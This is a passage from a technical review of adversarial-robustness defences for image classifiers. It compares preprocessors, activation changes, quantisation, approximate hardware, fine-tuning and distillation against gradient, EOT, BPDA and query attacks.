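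Stalder and colleagues first tested the preprocessor without adversarial training, on a small network called EfficientNet-B0. Their EOT attack took 50 steps and averaged the gradient over two random draws at each step. These are the CIFAR-10 results with ε at about 8/255:

| Network | Clean | Ten-step APGD | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter only | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
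| Noise only | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then 10 filter passes | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 filter passes at inference | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The combination gained more than its two parts did separately, but the ten-pass version was half as accurate under EOT as under APGD. Two draws are also very few for such strong noise, so 18.9% and 30.8% may be well above the true robust accuracy.

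Single-step adversarial training, using the method of Wong and colleagues, gave higher accuracy than the preprocessor both on clean images and under the EOT attack. This comparison is slightly uncertain because Stalder and colleagues rescaled the images for the adversarially trained network before attacking it. If they did not also rescale the attack's budget, the attack was weaker than the one on the preprocessor. The preprocessor was more accurate under two L2 attacks (65.1% against 58.6%, and 56.6% against 20.9%), but neither attack averaged over the noise.

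On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone did about as well as the combination (36.1% against 37.1% under EOT). The gain from combining the two methods may therefore be specific to CIFAR-10 or the settings used there.

### The same preprocessor with adversarial training

The stronger results come from adversarially trained WideResNets. In a name such as WRN-28-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

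| Network | Filter passes at inference | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | None | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| | 50 | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | None | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| | 80 | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | None | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| | 80 | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | None | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
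| | 100 | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WRN-94-16, earlier best | None | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

Networks without the preprocessor contain no randomness, so averaging over draws would not change their results. Their AutoAttack figure should therefore be compared with the preprocessor's EOT figure. By that comparison, the preprocessor raises the robust accuracy of the 2,400-epoch WRN-28-10 by 6.5 points instead of 8.7, with no loss of clean accuracy. The largest network with the preprocessor no longer beats the earlier best, scoring 73.00% against 73.71%.

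Stalder and colleagues could not fully reproduce published accuracies for the plain networks, even with the same settings, so part of the gain might disappear against a better-trained baseline. For WRN-82-12, they took the plain result from another team, which had trained on three times as many generated images. The extra images probably account for some of the 2.9-point difference in clean accuracy.

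They also designed an attack, TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and follows gradients through the filter alone. The noise averages to zero, so they treat the filtered noiseless image as the preprocessor's average output. Adding the preprocessor still raised accuracy under TABPDA by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget, but the unusually large gains they had seen at larger budgets mostly disappeared. They conclude that gradient masking by the filter probably explains those larger gains, but that much of the improvement at the standard budget is genuine.

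TABPDA may be too weak to test the defence properly, for two reasons. A bilateral filter's weights depend on the colours in its input, so averaging many filtered noisy images does not give the same result as filtering the noiseless image. The difference could be large here, because the noise is wider than the filter's colour range. TABPDA, which used only ten steps, also did worse than ordinary APGD against an undefended network on the ImageNet subset, leaving 16.1% accuracy compared with APGD's 10.9%.

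The preprocessor may also weaken adversarial training, as similar additions seem to have done in the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Stalder and colleagues note that masking hinders the PGD attack used in training and suggest training against TABPDA instead.

Some of the gain is probably real, because it remained under EOT on all the networks, but its size is uncertain because the paper doesn't state how many draws the EOT version of AutoAttack used. A stronger test would use BPDA or exact gradients through the whole preprocessor, with at least 20 draws per step and several hundred steps. It would also check that more draws no longer lower accuracy. Until such a test confirms the 6.5-point gain, a buyer should treat it as provisional.

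### The overhead of 100 filter passes

Stalder and colleagues support their claim of negligible overhead by counting arithmetic operations. Ten filter passes over a CIFAR-10 image take 3.58 million operations, and their formula gives about 25 million for 80 passes and 31 million for 100. A forward pass through WRN-28-10 takes 10.49 billion operations, so 80 filter passes add 0.24%. For WRN-82-12, 100 filter passes add 0.06% to the operations in a forward pass.

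The preprocessor's share of the arithmetic is much larger for small networks and larger images. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so 100 filter passes would take about 1.5 billion operations. A standard MobileNet, designed for phones, needs about 1.1 billion to classify the image, so the preprocessor would more than double the total.

Operation counts are also a poor guide to delay, because each filter pass has to wait for the one before it. If a pass took 0.1 milliseconds, mostly to start the operation and move data, 100 passes would take 10 milliseconds. A camera whose network takes 25 milliseconds per frame would then need 35 and miss its 33-millisecond limit. Stalder and colleagues report no inference times, so their claim holds for arithmetic on wide networks but is untested for latency.

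The case for the method is stronger as a replacement for a larger network. WRN-28-10 with 80 filter passes scored 70.9% under the EOT version of AutoAttack, close to the 71.41% of plain WRN-82-12, with about a fifth of the arithmetic per image. Its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. If the robustness holds up, using the smaller network would save far more arithmetic at inference than the filter adds.

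### Noise against attackers who can only submit queries

Noise has its best case against an attacker who has no access to the network's weights. Such an attacker has to estimate gradients from the scores that a service returns. A common method adds a small random change μu to the image, where u is a random direction and μ the step size, and measures the effect:

estimated gradient = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ × u

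Here f is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, which the attacker wants to reduce. If the service adds fresh noise to every query, each of the two readings of f shifts by a random amount, so the attacker can no longer easily tell whether a difference between them came from the chosen change or from the noise.

Suppose the attacker's change lowers the lead by 0.01, while the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each reading. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.028, and the attacker gets the direction right only 64% of the time. Getting it right 95% of the time takes about 22 pairs of queries instead of one, so an attack that needs 5,000 queries might need about 110,000. If a service allows 1,000 queries a day per account, the attack would take 110 days instead of five.

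Adding random noise to the input adds almost nothing to inference time, since the service draws one set of random numbers and still runs the network once. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested this defence against eight query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and concluded that even small noise can neutralise most of them. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that noise raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by up to 23.1% under Square Attack while maintaining clean accuracy.

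The protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise, ν, to the attacker's step, μ. Qin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of queries this attack needs, which grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². By that formula, noise twice as large as the attacker's step raises the limit about 15-fold compared with no noise, but this doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need that many queries.

In the experiments, a standard gradient-estimation attack called NES almost never failed when the noise size ν and the attacker's step size μ were both 0.01, so small noise can be useless against an attacker who takes equally large steps. However, larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. Raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

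More noise also lowers clean accuracy, so Qin and colleagues fine-tune the network on noisy images to let it tolerate a larger ν. The finding of Gao and colleagues suggests a drawback, since a network that has learned to ignore noise also returns steadier scores to the attacker. Fine-tuning is useful only if the extra noise it allows outweighs this steadying effect, which a defender can check by measuring how much the scores vary when the same image is submitted repeatedly.

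An attacker can also average the noise away by submitting the same image many times. Qin and colleagues argue that this has a limited effect when ν/μ is large, and Gao and colleagues agree that randomness hinders attackers who can make only a few queries. A service that averages several noisy predictions to steady its own answers removes some of the noise for the attacker.

Adding noise to queries does not stop a transfer attack, because the attacker can add similar noise to the substitute network, average over it without limit, and submit only the finished image. The defence is therefore a reasonable addition for an online service that keeps its weights private and limits queries, but it gives little protection to a network that ships inside a phone or camera.

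## Changes to activations, precision and hardware

Some defences change the network's activation functions, its number format or the chip that runs it. These changes add no attack steps to training, and some let the classifier run with fewer resources than the undefended version. Many also disturb the gradients that attacks use, so accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack is weak evidence of their robustness.

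### Smooth activations

The sudden change in ReLU's slope at zero, which made the gradient penalty fail on ResNet-50, can also mislead an attack. A neuron just below zero adds nothing to the input gradient, although a tiny change to the image might switch it on. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this weakens adversarial training, which relies on gradients for both the attack and the weight update. One of their replacements is parametric softplus:

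f(x) = (1/10) · ln(1 + e^(10x))

It stays close to ReLU, but its slope rises gradually, from 0.27 at −0.1 to 0.73 at +0.1.

To isolate the effect of the gradient, they first kept ReLU in the forward pass and used softplus's slope only in the backward pass. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks at ε = 4/255 and tested it with 200 PGD steps:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
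|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU throughout) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Softplus slope in the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Softplus slope in the weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Softplus slope in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Softplus in the forward pass too | about the same | 38.7% |
| SiLU throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Extra computation was a poor substitute for a smooth activation function. With ReLU, a second attack step added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8. A smooth function that, like ReLU, is zero for all negative inputs reached 40.3% robust accuracy, so most of the gain seems to come from smoothness.

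Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because a smooth activation function also improves the attacker's gradients. Accuracy fell from 48.7% under five PGD steps to 42.3% under 200, and reached zero at ε = 16/255.

But the 9.3-point gain has not carried over to other training recipes. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with three-step PGD, SiLU beat ReLU by only 1.8 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that softplus gained 2.3 points under AutoAttack and GELU gained 0.7, while SiLU made the network worse. In a similar comparison in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), with ten-step PGD training, GELU gained 1.4 points over ReLU and SiLU gained 0.8. It is reasonable to expect a gain of one or two points, and the best function varies with the dataset.

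Xie and colleagues describe replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function as free. The change adds no passes through the network, but most smooth functions compute an exponential, while ReLU only compares a number with zero. The extra computation could matter on a very small chip. The replacement has to be made before adversarial training, because a network trained with ReLU would need retraining afterwards.

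### Activations that break the gradient

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately made the gradient useless to attackers. Their method keeps only a layer's k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has ten outputs, k is 1, and the two largest are 5.00 and 4.99. If a change to the image lowers the first by 0.02, that output becomes zero and the second is kept instead, so the next layer receives a completely different signal. Xiao and colleagues reported better robustness under white-box attacks with "no significant overhead".

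Their white-box attacks used gradients that the activation had made unreliable. For attacks without gradients, they relied on transfer from an independently trained copy, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that this attack was not adaptive either. By averaging gradients, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack to 0.16%, and that of the version without adversarial training from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. PGD training alone usually keeps more than 40%, so the new activation had cancelled most of the benefit of adversarial training.

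Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) uses randomness instead, and can be added to a trained network. In each layer it draws r outputs with replacement, choosing each with a probability p proportional to its absolute size. Outputs that are never drawn become zero. The others are divided by their chance of being drawn at least once, q = 1 − (1 − p)^r, which keeps the average signal unchanged. If the outputs are 6, 3 and 1 and r = 3, these chances are 94%, 66% and 27%, so the smallest output usually becomes zero and otherwise becomes 3.7.

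The 0% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues reported for SAP came from a faulty implementation of the defence. SAP should average its predictions over many forward passes, but their code used only one and kept clean accuracy up by drawing twice as many outputs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected this in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Against the corrected defence, the attack produced the attacker's chosen class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

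They then noticed that adversarial examples made on the undefended network fooled SAP 70% of the time, which suggested gradient masking. So they kept the random pruning in the forward pass and used the undefended network's gradient in the backward pass, a form of BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0.1% at ε = 0.031, which supported the original conclusion even though the original evidence for it was wrong.

SAP also needs far more computation than it first appears to. The corrected version averaged 100 passes per image, which would take 2.5 seconds on the camera whose network needs 25 milliseconds per pass.

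### MeanSparse

MeanSparse modifies a network that has already had adversarial training. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small deviations of a feature from its average carry little information about the image but still give an attacker room to work. Their method has four steps:

1. Freeze the weights and run the training set through the network once, recording the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel before each activation function.
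2. Choose a single factor α for the whole network.
3. Replace every value within ασ of its channel's mean by the mean, and leave other values alone.
4. Try several values of α and keep one that raises robust accuracy without much loss of clean accuracy.

With μ = 0.50, σ = 0.40 and α = 0.2, every value from 0.42 to 0.58 becomes 0.50, so an attacker who moves a feature from 0.55 to 0.45 doesn't change the output. But, as with rounding, a small change that crosses the edge of this range is amplified, so moving the feature from 0.57 to 0.59 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.59.

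The gains under AutoAttack, on networks that already led or nearly led RobustBench, were:

| Dataset and attack | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, per-pixel | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, per-pixel | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

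The pass over the training set took about 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 89 to 101 minutes on ImageNet. Attacks on the modified networks took 2% to 3% longer, which suggests a similarly small delay at inference. The search for α adds an attack run for each value tried. This search is necessary because a poor choice can lower clean accuracy, which fell from 73.58% to 61.78% on one ImageNet network with α = 0.5.

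Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients, since its slope is zero inside the band. If features followed a normal curve, α = 0.2 would block the gradient through about 16% of them. They therefore designed an attack for an adversary who knows every mean and standard deviation. It maximises

L(x + δ) − λ · Σ ‖m ⊙ (z − z′)‖

where z and z′ are the features before and after the perturbation, m is 1 for features inside the band and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the attack from spending effort on changes that the operator would erase.

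On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 53.56% under this attack, compared with 53.89% under ordinary 50-step PGD. The unmodified network scored 51.56%, so most of the gain remained. But the attack still has no gradient to follow inside the flat band. The obvious next steps would be BPDA with a slope of 1 inside the band, and an attack that starts from the unmodified network's adversarial examples, as the attack on SAP did. The adaptive test also covered only this small network, not the record holders.

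Two other results are evidence against gradient masking. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the ResNet-18 gained 2.9 points, more than the 1.3 it gained under gradient attacks. When Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to a network without adversarial training, accuracy at ε = 8/255 stayed at zero, whereas strong masking usually makes even an undefended network look robust.

No other team seems to have published an adaptive attack on MeanSparse. Its leaderboard results come from AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks because designers may tune their defences to it. The gain is probably mostly real, but a determined attacker could plausibly remove one or two points, nearly all of the gain.

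### A smaller network behind a denoising encoder

A denoising autoencoder is a pair of networks trained to remove noise from images. The encoder compresses a noisy image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds a clean image from that code. Placed in front of a classifier, the pair acts as a learned filter, but it adds computation, and its reconstruction errors cause the classifier to mislabel some clean images.

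In *Code-Bridged Classifier (CBC)*, Behnia, Mirzaeian and colleagues (2020) keep the encoder and discard the decoder. They also remove the classifier's first few convolutional layers because, they reason, these only turn the rebuilt image back into a code. They then train the shortened classifier on the encoder's output, keeping the encoder's weights fixed.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the arithmetic by 68%, from 0.59 billion multiply-and-add operations per image to 0.19 billion. The time to classify the validation set fell by only 29%, from 1,673 seconds to 1,192, but the overhead is still negative.

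The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Behnia and colleagues tested with FGSM, an iterative version of it, and two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They do not make clear whether the attacks used the gradients of the new network or those of the original classifier, and their argument for protection mainly concerns black-box attackers. There is little reason to expect more protection than that, because the encoder learned to remove random noise, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that training on random noise gives almost no protection against FGSM.

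Unlike the pruning defences, this network has no step that blocks the gradient, so anyone with the weights could run PGD and AutoAttack on it without modification, probably within an hour. Until someone does, it is better to regard the network as a compression method than as a defence.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores weights, activations or both with fewer bits. In the extreme case, a binary network, every weight is −1 or +1. The weights then take 1/32 of the memory of 32-bit weights, and multiplying by them only involves changing signs. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed robustness to some attacks as a further benefit, but warned that certain binary networks mask their gradients.

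Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that masking explained nearly all of the apparent robustness. Binary weights can produce very large class scores, which mask the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as described earlier. The remedy is again to rescale the scores, here by multiplying them all by a small number β before computing the loss. One of their two rules for choosing β keeps the top probability below 0.99. For a ten-class network whose scores span a range of 100, any β below 0.068 satisfies this rule.

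On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, they measured:

| Network | Clean | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
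| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The 78.01% in the last row came from a network with no defence, yet it is higher than MeanSparse's record on the same dataset.

Binary networks can still benefit from adversarial training. After seven-step PGD training, three kinds of binary-weight ResNet-18 had about 39% to 42% accuracy under the strongest attack on each, compared with 47% for the 32-bit version. Quantisation therefore saved memory but lowered accuracy under attack by about five to eight points.

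*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) attributes masking to quantised activations and finds no apparent robustness from quantised weights alone, which doesn't match the table above. The difference may come from how the binary weights were trained. *ARBiBench* (2023) lists other conflicting findings, including one that quantised networks are more vulnerable than 32-bit ones, especially above three bits.

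Rounding erases some changes and enlarges others, as it does with pixel values, so it can explain both gains and losses in robustness. Later layers can then amplify the changes that remain. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) adds a penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, so that perturbations stay small enough for rounding to remove. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports the same pattern in tests. Networks with two or four bits did better than 32-bit ones at small perturbation budgets, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the budget grew. They gave little protection against adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image without a tight limit on each pixel. Patches made on a 32-bit network still worked at eight, four and two bits.

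### Defensive Approximation

*Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) changes the multiplier circuit. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (its significant digits), and multiplying the mantissas uses 81% of a multiplier's power. Many small adders carry out this step. An exact adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry C from its neighbour, and returns A + B + C. The replacement adder outputs B as the sum bit and A as the outgoing carry, which counts double, so it returns 2A + B. The result is off by A − C and is wrong for four of the eight possible inputs.

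In simulation, the new multiplier used 51% less energy and was 71% faster than an exact 32-bit one. Without retraining, accuracy fell only from 97.93% to 97.67% on handwritten digits and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10. But a multiplier for Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, saved 60% of both energy and time with no loss of accuracy. The Bfloat16 multiplier gave no robustness, so robustness is the only reason to choose the new multiplier over it. These savings apply only to the multiplier, and a chip also uses energy to move data.

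Most of the evidence for robustness comes from transfer. Guesmi and colleagues made adversarial examples on the exact network and counted how many also fooled the altered one:

| Attack | Approximate, digits | Approximate, CIFAR-10 | Four-bit quantised, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 38% | 60% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 17% | 68% |

These figures show that the two networks make mistakes on different images, but not that either makes fewer. Suppose the exact network changes its answer once an image has moved 3.0 brightness levels in some direction, and the altered network at 3.2. An attack that stops at 3.1 fools only the exact network, but 0.1 levels more would fool both. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that works, so it stops very close to the boundary, and it transferred worst of the three attacks. Tramèr and colleagues add that training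 from different starting weights can make even two networks with the same architecture differ enough for attacks to transfer poorly.

*DNNShield* (2022) tested this by making adversarial examples that the exact network misclassified with high confidence, well past the decision boundary. Approximate circuits corrected many low- and medium-confidence examples, but defences with fixed error rates could not reliably detect the high-confidence ones. The tests used 8-bit multipliers instead of Guesmi and colleagues' 32-bit design.

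Guesmi and colleagues also ran a white-box test in which the attacker knew the circuit. They had to simulate every multiplication in software, and one adversarial example took five to six days on a laptop, so they tried only Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on a few digits. Both attacks succeeded but needed larger changes, by an average of 1.23 in L2 norm for Carlini-Wagner and 5.12 for DeepFool. Both attacks look for the smallest change, so the gap between these figures suggests that DeepFool searched badly. Neither figure measures robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget.

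The altered multiplier may mask gradients because it makes the classifier more confident. It makes 96% of products larger in absolute value, and it raised the share of digits classified with a lead of more than 0.8 from under 20% to 74.5%. Higher confidence shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, as it did in binary networks.

### Testing an altered chip

At five to six days per image, a test on 1,000 images would take about 15 years. A credible white-box test therefore starts with a faster way to run the altered network:

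1. **Run the real arithmetic in the forward pass**, on the chip or in an exact simulation. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible products, which fit in a small table. A 32-bit one needs the actual hardware or custom graphics-card code.
2. **Use ordinary arithmetic in the backward pass.** This is BPDA, with the exact multiplier as the stand-in.
3. **Find out whether the errors are random.** The approximate multiplier always returns the same product for the same two numbers, so one run per step is enough. A chip with random faults needs EOT.
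4. **Rescale the scores or use the DLR loss**, in case high confidence has flattened the gradient.
5. **Run a query attack on the altered network directly.** Such attacks need no gradients, so odd arithmetic does not stop them.
6. **Report robust accuracy at a fixed budget** on several hundred images, next to the exact network's.

When a defence relies on random errors, its apparent benefit can reverse if the attack averages its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined networks with noise injected into their layers. The noise improved accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, but when the attack averaged its gradients, the noisy networks were less accurate than the same networks without noise.

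### Training on an undervolted graphics card

Lowering a chip's supply voltage saves power but slows its transistors, so some calculations finish too late and come out wrong. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, trained networks on a graphics card held at the lowest stable voltage. Nearly all the errors fell in the mantissa, where they change a number only slightly. The trained network runs at normal voltage as an ordinary, deterministic classifier, so standard white-box attacks can be used on it without BPDA or EOT.

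Under 100-step PGD, the undervolted networks were more robust than those trained at normal voltage, both with and without adversarial training. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks, so larger networks may benefit less. Omidi and colleagues call the results preliminary.

The faults were so small that running a trained network at low voltage barely changed its accuracy, and the difference between two training runs could be partly due to chance. A stronger test would repeat each comparison with several random seeds and add AutoAttack. Adding noise of the same size in software would show whether the voltage matters.

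The reported power saving is 33.9% to 38.8%. Dynamic power varies with the square of the voltage, so going from 1.031 to 0.806 volts should reduce it by 38.9%. The published figures match this rule so closely that they may have been calculated rather than measured. If so, the real saving is probably smaller, because leakage power falls only in proportion to the voltage. Finding the lowest stable voltage also takes trial runs for each network and dataset.

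### Which proposals have faced an adaptive attack

| Proposal | Result of the strongest test | Test still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacked adaptively by others** | | |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% claimed, 0.16% left | None |
| Stochastic activation pruning (one of its designers took part) | 0.1% left | None |
| Binary networks without adversarial training | Up to 78.01% under PGD, 0.01% after rescaling | None |
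| **Attacked adaptively only by their designers** | | |
| MeanSparse | Gain of 2.0 points left on a small network | BPDA on the record-holding networks |
| Defensive Approximation | Larger changes needed on a few digits | Robust accuracy at a fixed budget |
| **Not attacked adaptively** | | |
| Smooth activations | Gains of about one to two points under AutoAttack | None obvious, since the gradients are intact |
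| Code-Bridged Classifier | Better than its baseline under older attacks | White-box PGD and AutoAttack |
| Undervolted training | Better than its baseline under 100-step PGD | AutoAttack and several seeds |

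## Reusing a robust model: fine-tuning, distillation and pruning

RobustBench offers many of its ranked networks for download, so developers can often start with one that is already adversarially trained. If none is suitable, a few epochs of adversarial training on an ordinary network may be enough. If a robust network is too slow for a phone, developers can use it to train a smaller one (distillation) or remove most of its weights (pruning). None of these methods hides gradients from an attacker, so AutoAttack is a fair first test.

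### A few adversarial epochs on an ordinary network

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, made ordinary classifiers robust in three steps:

1. Train a network on clean images, or download one.
2. Switch to PGD examples at a very low learning rate (the size of each weight update), and raise the rate smoothly over the first few epochs.
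3. Lower the rate quickly and stop after ten epochs.

The slow start helps the network keep what it learned from clean images. The fast decay limits robust overfitting, which got worse in tests the longer the learning rate stayed constant.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |
| | Fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 min |
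| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | 62% | 20.50% | about 5,000 min |
| | Fine-tuning | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 min |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
| | Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |

The tenfold saving assumes that the ordinary network already exists. With ten attack steps, ten epochs of fine-tuning take 110 passes over the training set, and the 200 epochs of ordinary training beforehand take another 200. Seven-step PGD training for 200 epochs takes 1,600 passes. The saving is about fifteenfold if the ordinary network can be downloaded and about fivefold if it has to be trained first.

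The gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 is less certain. The PGD baseline is the older run by Shafahi and colleagues on a slightly different network, and early stopping might have improved its result. Jeddi and colleagues also didn't use AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD-trained networks scored 3.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. With a similar drop, the fine-tuned network would score about 48% under AutoAttack.

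Fine-tuning gives better results when it starts from a better network. An ImageNet ResNet-50 whose ordinary training used about a billion extra images reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy after the same 32 hours of fine-tuning.

A team that has to train from scratch can use the same idea within a single run. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) introduces adversarial examples only partway through training. This cut one CIFAR-10 run from 9.5 hours to 6.8, with about the same accuracy as full adversarial training on the same shortened schedule.

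### Moving to a new task

Fine-tuning is harder when the task changes as well. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adapted ordinary pretrained networks to small specialised datasets, using adversarial examples from the first epoch. Some networks learned almost nothing. With stronger training attacks, accuracy on the new task took longer to start rising, which left little training time on the hardest tasks.

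Their remedy is to raise the perturbation budget during training. The first epochs use clean images, ε then rises in a straight line, and the last epochs use the full budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255:

| Task | ResNet-50, fixed ε | ResNet-50, rising ε | ConvNeXt, fixed ε | ConvNeXt, rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 8.40% / 2.90% | 53.10% / 11.10% | 7.60% / 4.50% | 78.40% / 38.00% |
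| Car models | 4.20% / 2.90% | 70.00% / 19.30% | 69.60% / 43.20% | 88.90% / 57.70% |
| Varied objects (Caltech) | 67.47% / 40.02% | 76.55% / 34.74% | 83.27% / 61.54% | 89.41% / 61.45% |

The schedule makes runs succeed that would otherwise fail, and it should also save computation because the clean epochs don't require generating attacks. On the easy Caltech task, however, it made ResNet-50 5.3 points less robust. Ngnawé and colleagues still count the result as an improvement, because accuracy averaged over all budgets from zero to 4/255 rose from 53.74% to 55.67%. That average is of limited use to anyone facing an attacker who will use the full budget.

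Whether to start instead from robust weights depends on how much training the buyer can do. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets. It compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. It tested the models on clean images, common corruptions such as blur, and AutoAttack under three distance measures.

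When all the weights were fine-tuned for 50 epochs, the best network was a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with ordinary pretraining and TRADES fine-tuning. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and tests, while the best robustly pretrained network ranked ninth. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or was limited to the last layer, robustly pretrained networks took the top three places, but the best averages were about 41% and 43%, respectively.

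The study found no robustly pretrained networks with 5 to 10 million parameters, the size it describes as suitable for small devices. Anyone who needs one has to start with weights from ordinary training or use distillation.

### Losing robustness on clean data

A robust model doesn't stay robust if you fine-tune all its weights on clean images. The clean loss doesn't penalise sensitivity to small perturbations, so training brings back any features that improve accuracy, even those that small perturbations can disrupt.

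*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) avoided this by retraining only the last layer of a robust ImageNet network. The retrained network was accurate and robust on CIFAR images without adversarial training on them. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, adds that the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, were also safe to retrain. Retraining more of the network caused a sharp drop in robustness.

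Retraining only the last layer may not be enough when the new task is very different. *CARTL* (2021) transferred robust networks from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to house numbers. Retraining the last few layers improved both clean and robust accuracy. As earlier layers were retrained too, clean accuracy kept rising but robustness fell to almost nothing. A sensible procedure is to unfreeze one block of layers at a time, run a PGD attack on a few hundred images after each change, and go back a step when robust accuracy drops.

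The claim that robust networks "transfer better" can also mislead buyers. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) found that robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 new classification tasks, but it compared their performance on those tasks, not their resistance to attack.

### Learning from a robust teacher

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). An early distillation defence used an ordinary teacher and no adversarial examples. It seemed to resist gradient attacks until Carlini and Wagner broke it with stronger ones. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites later findings that robustness comes from adversarial training, and that distillation only transfers it from teacher to student.

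RSLAD, which Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, minimises

(1 − α) · D(S(x), T(x)) + α · D(S(x′), T(x))

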